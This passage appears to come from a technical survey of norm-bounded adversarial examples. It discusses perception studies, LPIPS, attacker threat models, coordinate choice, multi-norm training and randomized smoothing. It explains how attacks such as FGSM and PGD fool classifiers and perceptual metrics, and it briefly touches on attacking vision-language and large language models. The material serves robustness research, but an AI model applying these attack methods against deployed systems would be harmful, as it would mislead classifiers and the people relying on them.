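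Sen and colleagues also tried three measures that are not pixel norms, including structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure. None of the measures they tested gave the same value for all the changes that people could just notice. The 3-norm came closest, but its values still varied considerably. This ranking depends on how they scaled the measures. They divided each by its value for the whole original image, so a measure whose values are small for all faint changes will appear to vary little. The case against the p-norms doesn't depend on this scaling.

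Changes were easier to notice in the experiment than they would be in practice, because someone checking a real system's inputs may never see the original.

### How visible the common limits are

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, gave people less time. They showed one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then asked whether the two images were the same. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. When a max-norm attack had altered one of the images, they called 7% of pairs different at a limit of 2 levels, 11% at 4 and 39% at 8.

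In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether individual photographs of birds had been altered. After seeing examples of altered and unaltered images, each participant judged 50 pictures (ten photographs in five versions each, from unaltered to altered within a limit of 8/255). *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a similar test with 25 altered and 25 unaltered images.

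| Study | Task | Noticed at 4/255 | Noticed at 8/255 | Noticed at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | compare two images shown briefly | 11% | 39% | not tested |
| Redgrave and Czajka | judge single bird photographs | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | judge single images | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

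The tasks, photographs and attacks all differed, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered most. The participants who judged birds had seen what the noise looked like and viewed several versions of each picture, which probably helped them. In the 2026 test, people made more mistakes on unaltered images when the limit was 8/255 than when it was 16/255, so some of the 27.4% were probably guesses.

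The results at 4/255 also conflict. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side and asked which one was altered. At 4/255 they did no better than chance, although most participants in the bird study had recognised altered images at the same limit.

A second experiment in the 2026 paper held the limit fixed and varied the attack. Ten people saw 40 images, all altered by up to 16/255, and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because participants had to choose exactly half, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how often people would notice each one. The figures still show that changes with the same max-norm limit can differ greatly in visibility.

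Changes therefore become visible below the limit of 8/255. Changes limited to 2/255 are closer to invisible, since people called those pairs different only slightly more often than identical pairs. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some changes at 8/255 even alter the class that people see in CIFAR-100 images.

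### Replacing the norm with a learned distance

The box also leaves out many changes that people would barely notice. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) point out that small enough noise is invisible, but a tiny rotation can be just as hard to see even though its norm is large. They propose limiting attacks with measures designed to follow human vision, including SSIM and a learned measure called LPIPS.

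LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a neural network responds to two images. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Run both images through a network trained to classify photographs.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the activations to a length of one, then adjust for the size of the layer.
3. Join all the activations for an image $x$ into one long vector, $\phi(x)$.
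4. Take the straight-line distance between the two vectors, $\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$.

Their study covered seven kinds of attack at three limits each. Across these combinations, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who called the images different. Even a network with random weights matched people's judgements better than the l2 norm of the pixels did.

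As with the norms, changing the measure changes the best attack step. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the same predicted gain as FGSM, $g \cdot \eta$, but limit how far the activations move. If $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel, the problem and its solution are

$$\max_{\eta}\; g \cdot \eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert J\eta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \eta \propto (J^\top J)^{-1} g$$

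where ε is now a limit on LPIPS distance. Suppose two pixels have equal gradients, but changing the first moves the activations twice as far as changing the second by the same amount. FGSM moves both pixels equally, while the new step moves the second four times as far as the first. Computing this step exactly is too expensive for a real network, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it. They also need an approximate method to bring an image back within the limit, which for a max-norm box takes only clipping.

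They then used attacks of this kind for adversarial training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column of the table counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under each of the study's five other attacks, which were max-norm noise, l2 noise, changes to JPEG data, slight warping and recolouring.

| Limit used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under max-norm attack at 4/255 | Accuracy under all five attacks |
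|---|---|---|---|
| max norm | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% |
| l2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% |

Training with LPIPS protected the network against a much wider range of changes but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images and under max-norm attack. The network was still vulnerable to attacks designed for the new limit, and the strongest cut its accuracy to 2.4%.

At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, people called 27% of that attack's image pairs different, compared with 9% for the group's other LPIPS attack. So despite the high overall correlation, two attacks with the same LPIPS limit can differ in visibility.

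LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can also target the measure itself. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used sets of three images, an original and two distorted copies. In each set, all the human judges had agreed on which copy was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu then perturbed that copy until the measure ranked it as farther from the original than the other copy.

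FGSM with a step of up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 6 grey levels, reversed 64% of the LPIPS rankings that had matched people's. PGD reversed 78% with changes of less than 4 levels. The attacks reversed fewer of the rankings made with the l2 norm of the pixels, 39% for FGSM and 24% for PGD. But before the attacks, the l2 norm had matched people's rankings on 80% of the sets, compared with 92% for LPIPS.

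Ghildyal and Liu themselves looked at the images and calculated the average change per pixel to check that the changes were invisible. Some of the perturbations may still have been visible, given how often people notice changes of 4 to 8 levels. Even so, only very strong grain would justify reversing a unanimous judgement.

On average, LPIPS describes what people see better than a max-norm limit does, but a test that relies on it can go wrong if an attack exploits errors in the measure. A max-norm limit doesn't have this weakness, because subtraction is enough to check whether any value has moved by more than 8 levels.

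### What attackers need

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, make the most detailed case against the idea that attackers need invisible changes. They divide attackers by what each is free to submit and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
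|---|---|---|
| indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that nobody can detect | none found |
| content-preserving perturbation | a given input, with any change that keeps its content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| non-suspicious input | anything that looks or sounds genuine | a hidden command to a voice assistant |
| content-constrained input | anything that carries a required message or function | spam or malware |
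| unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone |

In the pay-per-view case, someone streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it, and a classifier searches for copies of the broadcast. The attacker has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already use changes like these, all of which lie far outside a small max-norm box.

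In the voice-assistant case, an attacker hides a command in an advertisement or voicemail to make a device unlock a door or buy something. The attacker can compose the sound from scratch, so it doesn't have to match an original recording, but it must not alarm anyone in the room. Even this constraint matters only if somebody is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud, since a spoken confirmation would alert the listener anyway.

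Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers could succeed only with undetectable changes but found none, though they allow that a real case may appear later. A less noticeable change often helps, since the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one or start from another input.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also examines the cases that other papers used to justify small perturbations. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, without knowing any machine learning. The strongest case for small perturbations was a number plate altered so that cameras misread it but police officers see it as normal. Its owner has a reason to keep the change subtle, but a clear spray that overexposes the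 photograph serves the same purpose and would also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate.

Low visibility matters more in the 2025 study of face photographs, where the noise protects photographs against people who would train an image generator on a few pictures of someone. People who post these photographs want them to look normal, so the method is more useful when the noise is hard to see. But this is still a preference, and some people might accept faint grain in exchange for better protection.

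Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that many systems have no human inspector. A company automates checks on millions of faces so that people don't have to look at them, and an attacker can wait until nobody is watching. Redgrave and Czajka instead consider a model working alongside human operators who could spot strange images. In that setting, an error caused by a 1/255 perturbation is more dangerous than one caused by an 8/255 perturbation, because the operator is unlikely to see the smaller change. How much visibility matters therefore depends on whether anyone looks at the input before the system acts on it.

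Practitioners have also doubted the threat. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but described attacks on machine learning as "futuristic". It attributes this view partly to researchers assuming unrealistic attackers.

### Ordinary mistakes and the cost of a defence

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can succeed without altering any input. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered images.

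In Redgrave and Czajka's CIFAR-10 results, an ordinary wide residual network misclassified 6.5% of unaltered images, so an attacker would need about 15 attempts on average to find an error. The same type of network trained with PGD misclassified 16.2%, which cuts the average to about 6.

In a passage of the same paper that gives a different view, Goodfellow replies that a test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, so it is too pessimistic to assume that attackers are always present and too optimistic to assume that they never are. Errors also differ in how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM tests a single point near each image. That point has no volume, yet most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it.

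Whether a defence is worth its cost then depends on the share of inputs that attackers have altered, $q$. The defence lowers the overall error rate if

$$q > \frac{\text{accuracy lost on unaltered inputs}}{\text{accuracy lost on unaltered inputs} + \text{accuracy gained on attacked inputs}}$$

For the two CIFAR-10 networks, PGD training lowers accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on unaltered images and raises it by 45.5 under attack at 8/255. It is therefore worthwhile if attackers alter more than 17.6% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison from an earlier paper, in which the break-even point for another defence was 7.1%.

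These calculations count every error equally and assume that attackers stay inside the box. A bank might accept many extra ordinary mistakes to prevent one expensive fraud. But a defence that blocks changes inside the box may do nothing to stop attackers who can leave it.

Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the second problem on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels, more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and placed no limit on the size of the change. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a random straight line across the image, which required no knowledge of the network. It took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

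### Why researchers keep the bound

Errors inside the box matter even without a realistic attacker. If a classifier calls a panda a gibbon after a change that leaves it plainly a panda, the classifier is wrong. Gilmer and colleagues agree that such errors "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible", but they suggest presenting the work as a contribution to machine learning in general instead of to security.

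Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes both Mądry and Goodfellow, also give a reason to study robustness that involves no attacker. Classifiers can outperform people on ordinary images and still do no better than random guessing after a small perturbation, which suggests that they reach their decisions in a very different way from people. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not measure. The argument holds even if people can see the perturbation, as long as they can still identify the object.

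An exact limit also makes results comparable. Two groups that test against a limit of 8/255 give the attacker the same options, and a third group can check their results with a stronger attack. By 2018, Carlini, Wagner and others had shown in this way that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Gilmer and colleagues see these repeated failures as a reason to distrust the measure, because finding the worst point in the box is computationally intractable in general, so researchers can easily overestimate robustness. But the failures came to light because the rules were clear. If inventors claimed only that their defence resisted "non-suspicious" images, they could dispute each counterexample by arguing that it looked suspicious.

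An exact limit also makes it possible to guarantee a classifier's answers by proof. The proof needs a precise description of the inputs it covers, and a box provides one by giving a range for each coordinate. Nobody has a comparable formula for the set of images that preserve a picture's content.

Robustness to small changes can also serve as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails inside the box is not safe from an attacker with more freedom. This reasoning applies to attackers who can set individual pixel values, such as someone who uploads a file. A person who sticks tape on a road sign cannot control each pixel that the camera records, so they may be unable to cause an error that depends on an exact pattern of tiny changes. A classifier that meets the requirement may still fail on larger changes, as the background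 attack on MNIST showed.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper treated norm-bounded examples as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best defences were training against the same limit used in the test, and their robustness did not seem to carry over. Laidlaw and colleagues' result of 0.5% accuracy under five attacks for a network trained with the max norm is further evidence of this.

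Borji concludes that the limit has led researchers to keep adjusting the same kinds of network when they should be looking for different ones. Borji would allow any change that leaves the true class the same, including visible noise, blur and changes of position. This would make the test harder, which Borji regards as an advantage because it would rule out more existing designs. Such a test would be closer to what users want from a classifier, but people would have to confirm the true class of the altered images, which a fixed limit was meant to make unnecessary.

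### The bound in research on newer models

Researchers have moved on to harder problems without solving the toy problem of small perturbations. Rando and colleagues (2025) say in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, and that weak evaluations have often held it back. They expect large language models to make matters worse because a general-purpose language model has no single task to secure, unlike an image classifier, which has one task with a correct answer. This makes it harder for researchers to agree on what counts as a successful attack and to compare defences.

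This assessment partly supports the case for the bound, because a clear limit let researchers discover that their defences had failed, which is harder when the problem is vague. It also weakens the case, because if years of work have not solved the simplest version of the problem, there is less reason to expect that work to lead to solutions for the others.

Researchers still use per-pixel limits when testing vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. The 2026 study that asked people to pick out altered images tested attacks on such models with limits of 8 and 16 grey levels. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, also used a limit of 8 grey levels (8/255) to test the confidence scores of four vision-language models. The limit carries over easily because the input image is still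 a grid of pixels.

Some recent work keeps the limit and drops the claim that people cannot see the changes. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing programs that detect AI-generated images, uses limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The average LPIPS distance from the original images rises from 0.09 at the smallest limit to 0.40 at the largest. The paper does not call the perturbations imperceptible at any of these limits, and it describes those at the two larger limits as "bounded, worst-case perturbations".

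## How the bound depends on the choice of coordinates

A max-norm limit applies to each coordinate separately, so it depends on which numbers describe the input. Two programs can store the same photograph in different coordinates without losing information, yet the same perturbation may stay within the limit in one version and exceed it in the other.

### Rotating and rescaling the coordinates

Suppose an image has two pixels and ε is 0.1. Instead of the two brightnesses, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a program could store

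$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. The table shows two changes in both sets of coordinates.

| Change in $(x_1, x_2)$ | Same change in $(u, v)$ | Max norm in $(x_1, x_2)$ | Max norm in $(u, v)$ | l2 norm in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.141, 0) | 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| (0.141, 0) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.141 | 0.1 | 0.141 |

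The first change is at a corner of the original box but outside the rotated one, and the reverse is true of the second. The l2 norm is the same in both systems because rotating the axes does not change straight-line distance. In n coordinates, a rotation can change the max norm by a factor of up to √n. For example, brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25 has a max norm of 0.25, but a rotation can turn it into a change of 7 in a single coordinate.

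FGSM depends on the axes too. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) in the original coordinates, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1). In the rotated coordinates, the gradient is (0.212, −0.495) and the sign step is again (0.1, −0.1), but converted back to pixel coordinates, this step is (0.141, 0), so the second pixel doesn't change.

Rescaling the coordinates affects both the max norm and the l2 norm. If every coordinate doubles, doubling the limit restores the original region. If only one coordinate doubles, the max-norm box becomes a rectangle in the original units and the l2 ball becomes an ellipse. Rotation, by contrast, leaves the l2 ball unchanged.

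The choice of coordinates matters in practice for colour images, because JPEG files usually store a brightness value and two colour differences instead of red, green and blue. Under the standard conversion, changing red, green and blue by at most 8 levels each changes each of the three JPEG values by at most 8. But a limit of 8 on the JPEG values lets blue change by up to 22 levels, red by 19 and green by 16.

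JPEG replaces the 64 pixels in each 8 by 8 block with the strengths of 64 wave patterns, from an even shade to a fine checkerboard. Brightening all 64 pixels by one level changes one strength by 8 and leaves the others alone, while changing one pixel by 8 levels changes no strength by more than 2. Both changes have an l2 norm of 8, whether measured in pixels or strengths, because the conversion in its usual scaling preserves that norm. But limiting the change in each pixel to 2 levels allows the even brightening and forbids the single-pixel change, while limiting the change in each strength to 2 does the opposite.

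The precision argument seems to favour a limit on the change to each pixel when each pixel is rounded separately, as in a camera. A JPEG file rounds the strengths of the wave patterns, so for photographs in that format, including those in ImageNet, the same argument would favour a limit on the change to each strength. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack with a max-norm limit on the changes to these strengths.

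### Features with different units

In a table of loan applicants, the coordinates might be age in years, income in dollars and home ownership, stored as 1 for yes and 0 for no. An ε of 1 would allow age to change by one year, income by one dollar and home ownership from no to yes, even though these changes have only their numerical size in common.

The usual remedy is standardisation, which measures each feature in units of its own standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 years for age and $40,000 for income. If 20% of applicants own a home, home ownership, coded as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.4. An ε of 0.1 then allows changes of up to 1.2 years in age, $4,000 in income and 0.04 in home ownership.

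Measuring each feature in standard deviations makes the limits comparable in a statistical sense, but a standard deviation measures how much people differ, not how easily one person can change a feature or whether the change matters. An applicant can misstate an income more easily than an age that the bank has checked, and a $4,000 change in income matters more for someone earning $15,000 than for someone earning $300,000.

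The yes-or-no field is a worse problem. Its standard deviation is at most 0.5, reached when half the applicants answer yes, so a switch from no to yes is always at least two standard deviations. A smaller ε can change a no only to impossible values such as 0.04, which rounds back to no.

The 2025 study *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* applied FGSM to standardised credit data with an ε of 0.05. The attack cut the model's accuracy from 81.3% to 75.6%, and cut the chance that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random applicant who repaid from 73.5% to 65.8%. The method can lock fields that an applicant cannot change and return the others to their valid ranges, such as 0 to 1 for the share of a credit limit in use. It checks features mostly one at a time, so an altered record can still be inconsistent, for example in its month-to-month payment history.

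In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) used FGSM on standardised features of web addresses and network traffic. The accuracy of their phishing detector fell from 91% to 30% at an ε of 0.3. The number of dashes in an address and whether a page contained insecure forms were among the features that influenced the detector most. FGSM can increase the number of dashes by a fraction, which an attacker cannot do.

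Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that attackers may not be able to change every feature independently, and describe their test as a realistic upper bound on what attackers can do. The box is too large in that respect, but it also excludes some realistic changes. An attacker may be able to switch a yes-or-no feature by editing one line of a page, but this moves the feature by at least two standard deviations, far beyond the limit of 0.3. Accuracy on real phishing sites could therefore be higher or lower than the measured accuracy.

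In the same study, PGD seemed weaker than FGSM, leaving the phishing detector with about 72% accuracy at an ε of 0.3. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that projection and standardised features made PGD's changes smaller. A simpler explanation is that they ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1, while FGSM moved it by the full 0.3.

### Separate limits and correlated features

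If each feature has its own limit, $\varepsilon_i$, the derivation of FGSM hardly changes, because the attacker still chooses each coordinate separately:

$$\eta_i = \varepsilon_i\,\text{sign}(g_i), \qquad g \cdot \eta = \varepsilon_1|g_1| + \dots + \varepsilon_n|g_n|$$

When each feature has its own limit, a limit of zero means the feature cannot be changed. Standardising the data and using one ε is the special case in which each feature's limit is ε times its standard deviation.

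In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) studied a more general version of this idea, limiting the norm of Ωη instead of the norm of η, where Ω is a matrix. A diagonal Ω sets a separate limit for each feature. They based these limits on how strongly each feature was correlated with the label, or on how much it contributed to the model's predictions, and allowed larger changes to the more important features.

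That choice concentrates training on the changes most likely to fool the model, but it does not ensure that the label stays correct. If a higher income makes an applicant more likely to repay, a large change in true income can change the correct label. A limit meant to preserve the label would be tighter for such a feature.

Other choices of Ω account for correlations between features. They lead to the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance matrix of the data, Σ:

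$$\sqrt{\eta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \eta}$$

Suppose two standardised features, such as a person's spending in two consecutive months, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.10, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.45. The max norm is 0.1 in both cases, although the second change is much less typical of the data. The Mahalanobis distance also stays the same under any rotation or change of units, as long as the covariance matrix Σ is transformed to match. But it depends on the dataset, so two groups with different data can measure different sizes for the same change.

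Erdemir and colleagues tested their unequal limits on malware, credit and spam data. For Windows malware, they trained detectors on 2,381 features of program files, then attacked them with working malware files to which existing tools had added bytes. These attacks altered only three groups of features, so a defender who knew this could hold the others fixed during training. At equal average l2 size, every detector trained with unequal limits caught more of the altered files than the detector trained with one limit for all features. The detector whose limits were based on the covariance of harmless files usually came closest to the one trained with knowledge of the attack. All the training used PGD with l2 limits, so the experiments show the value of unequal limits but do not test a max-norm box with unequal sides.

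### Words and other discrete inputs

Text has no natural small step. A language model receives each token as an identification number, and adding 1 to that number can give the number of an unrelated word.

Another way to represent a token is as a list with a 1 in that token's position and a 0 everywhere else. Replacing "good" with either "great" or "terrible" then changes two entries by 1, so both edits have a max norm of 1. Rewriting the whole document also gives a max norm of 1. An ε below 1 therefore allows no valid edit, and an ε of 1 allows every edit. The l0 measure counts the changed words, which distinguishes one edit from a hundred, but even one edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

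Embeddings are continuous, so FGSM can perturb them, as Ciosek and colleagues did. But most points near an embedding do not correspond to any token, and the axes are largely arbitrary. In many models, an engineer could rotate every embedding and adjust the later weights to compensate without changing any output, but the rotation would change which perturbations satisfy a max-norm bound.

### Harmless changes outside the box

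In images, the box excludes some changes that clearly preserve the label. Moving a crisp black-and-white digit sideways by one pixel turns some pixels along its edges from black to white or from white to black. This change has a max norm of 1, the same as a single faulty pixel, so by this measure the moved digit is farther from the original than some images of other digits are.

A visible patch, such as a sticker on an object, is outside the box for the same reason, and bounding the l2 norm instead does not help much. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph and can have an l2 norm of up to 87, while the corners of an 8/255 box are at an l2 distance of 12 from its centre. A limit on the patch's area describes this attack better than a limit on either norm.

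Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. A 30-degree tilt is visible, but the objects usually remain easy to recognise. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

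| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, max norm | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, max norm | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

Max-norm training made the MNIST network more vulnerable, mainly to shifts. Under the worst shift without rotation, its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, max-norm training raised worst-case accuracy by about three percentage points, but accuracy remained very low.

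Following the gradient works badly for this kind of attack because the loss has many small peaks as the attack's three parameters, one angle and two distances, vary. A gradient attack left the ordinary MNIST network with 79.8% accuracy, while trying ten random combinations left it with 73.3%. Training on the worst of ten random combinations, and taking a vote over several randomly moved copies of each test image, raised worst-case accuracy to 98% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Networks can therefore learn to handle these changes, although they do not learn this from max-norm training.

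### Models trained for one norm

A defence could still be worthwhile if training inside the box also protected a network against changes outside it. The table shows three networks trained only for the max norm. The first two are from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019). The third is from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 defences under four norms.

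| Network | Max norm | l2 norm | l1 norm | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh | 91.1% (limit 0.3) | 11.3% (limit 2) | 12.1% (limit 10) | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh | 71.0% (limit 4/255) | not tested | 16.4% (limit 7.8) | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Scionis and colleagues | 66.7% (limit 8/255) | 62.7% (limit 0.5) | 7.8% (limit 12) | not tested |

The last network kept most of its accuracy under the l2 attack but not under the l1 attack. The sizes of the limits may explain this. An l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 2 levels, well within a box of 8 levels. An l1 budget of 12 can switch 12 colour values from fully off to fully on, far outside the box. Robustness seems to carry over when attacks under the new limit mostly stay inside the old one.

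On MNIST, the l2 attack can leave the box as well, since a budget of 2 lets the attacker raise about 40 pixels by slightly more than 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh found that their max-norm network was especially weak against this attack because its first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below roughly the training limit. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an attacker who stays within the limit cannot raise them enough to pass the filter.

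This thresholding also masks the gradient. Raising a pixel from 0 has no effect until it passes the threshold, so its gradient is zero and a gradient attack does not raise it. The network therefore looked robust to gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks. It was still vulnerable to attacks that used only its predictions, such as one that starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original.

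### Training for several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks to resist several kinds of change. For each training image, they ran one attack of each kind and trained on whichever example gave the highest loss. The MNIST network they trained for the max, l1 and l2 norms learned the same thresholding and again seemed robust to gradient attacks. When they added gradient-free attacks and required the right answer under all three limits, its accuracy was only 52.4%. Networks trained for a single norm reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% when tested on that norm, so a network that lost no accuracy by training for all three could have reached 71.8%.

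The drop in accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10. A network trained against both max-norm and l1 noise reached 61.1% accuracy against both, while networks trained and tested on only one type reached 71.0% for the max norm and 66.2% for the l1 norm. Training only against l1 noise gave 53.1% accuracy against both types, far more than the 16.4% from training only against max-norm noise.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflict between norms is unavoidable on a simple task. In a version with concrete numbers, each input has the 784 weak coordinates of the earlier example, which average 0.1 in the first class and −0.1 in the second, and one strong coordinate, which is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. Two attackers use different limits:

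1. The max-norm attacker may change every coordinate by 0.2. Starting from the first class, this attacker reverses all the weak averages and leaves the strong coordinate at 1.
2. The l1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. Starting from the second class, this attacker raises the strong coordinate from −1 to 1 and leaves the weak ones alone.

Both attacks produce inputs with a strong coordinate of 1 and weak coordinates that average −0.1. These inputs look exactly alike but come from opposite classes, so any classifier that labels one correctly must misclassify the other, and its average accuracy against the two attackers cannot exceed 50%.

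Real images need not behave this way, and the CIFAR-10 results show that a network can withstand attacks under both norms on more than half of the images. The proof still explains why a larger network or more training cannot always remove the conflict, and it shows that a feature can be robust under one norm and fragile under another.

An attacker can also combine changes. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a partial rotation and shift with a proportionately smaller max-norm perturbation, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained against both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

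### Evidence that max-norm training carries over

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *Adversarial examples and where to find them*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the max-norm limit. They compared small MNIST networks trained with several methods, three of which had both a version with a max-norm limit of 0.1 and a version with an l2 limit. For two of these three methods, including ordinary adversarial training, the max-norm version was more robust in both norms. One of these networks even outperformed a network trained with a method designed to protect against every $l_p$ norm. For the third method, each version was better over a different range of perturbation sizes.

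Part of the reason may be that inputs close to the decision boundary in one norm are often close in the others. For a linear classifier, the max-norm distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the l1 norm of the weights, and the l2 distance is the margin divided by their l2 norm. The two distances are therefore proportional when the weights are fixed. Neural networks do not follow this rule exactly, and the thresholding network shows how far they can depart from it.

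The findings of Risse and colleagues conflict with those of Tramèr and Boneh, whose max-norm training raised MNIST accuracy under l2 attack only from 8.5% to 11.3%. Their larger training limit of 0.3 may have encouraged stronger thresholding. Risse and colleagues also estimated robustness with attacks, so gradient masking may have inflated their estimates. They found that their estimates closely matched exact distances for one simple network, but this does not rule out masking in the others.

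Kang and colleagues compared the norms on larger images by training ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and testing them against 32 attacks, covering five kinds of change at several sizes. Compared with max-norm training, l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy under max-norm attacks but higher accuracy under l1 attacks, JPEG attacks and elastic distortion, which bends the image smoothly. This held across the range of limits at which max-norm training was useful, so the result does not depend on how they matched one pair of limits.

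Transfer between other kinds of change was worse. Training against strong elastic distortion improved accuracy under that attack and lowered it under all the others. Kang and colleagues also showed that an unbalanced choice of perturbation sizes can make one kind of attack seem stronger than it is. A claim that robustness transfers therefore needs tests at several values of ε.

On this evidence, max-norm training can protect against other faint changes spread across many pixels, but there is no good reason to expect it to protect against concentrated changes or movements of the image. For natural photographs, Kang and colleagues' results favour training with an l2 limit if the defender expects more than one kind of attack.

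### Guarantees based on random noise

The choice of norm also affects what researchers can prove. One popular method, randomised smoothing, turns any classifier into one with a guarantee:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

If the correct class is chosen with probability $p$ and a single other class has the remaining probability, a theorem by Cohen and colleagues guarantees the correct answer for every perturbation with an l2 norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A standard normal variable falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. When $p$ is 99%, the bound is 2.33σ for any number of coordinates.

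A max-norm box with limit ε reaches out to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ at its corners. To cover the whole box, the l2 guarantee has to extend that far, so

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $σ = 0.12$ and $p = 99\%$, the method guarantees a box of about 1.3 grey levels for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.2 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Guaranteeing 8 levels for the photograph would require noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white.

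Smoothing works only if the noise makes the perturbed image hard to tell from the original, and a perturbation that changes every coordinate becomes easier to detect as $n$ grows. The same effect lets an ideal observer detect a faint pattern in a noisy photograph.

Changing the kind of noise does not avoid the problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that any noise distribution that gives a max-norm guarantee for every possible classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to $n$ in at least 99% of the coordinates. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that, among distributions with independent noise in each coordinate, Gaussian noise gives a guarantee with essentially the best possible dependence on dimension.

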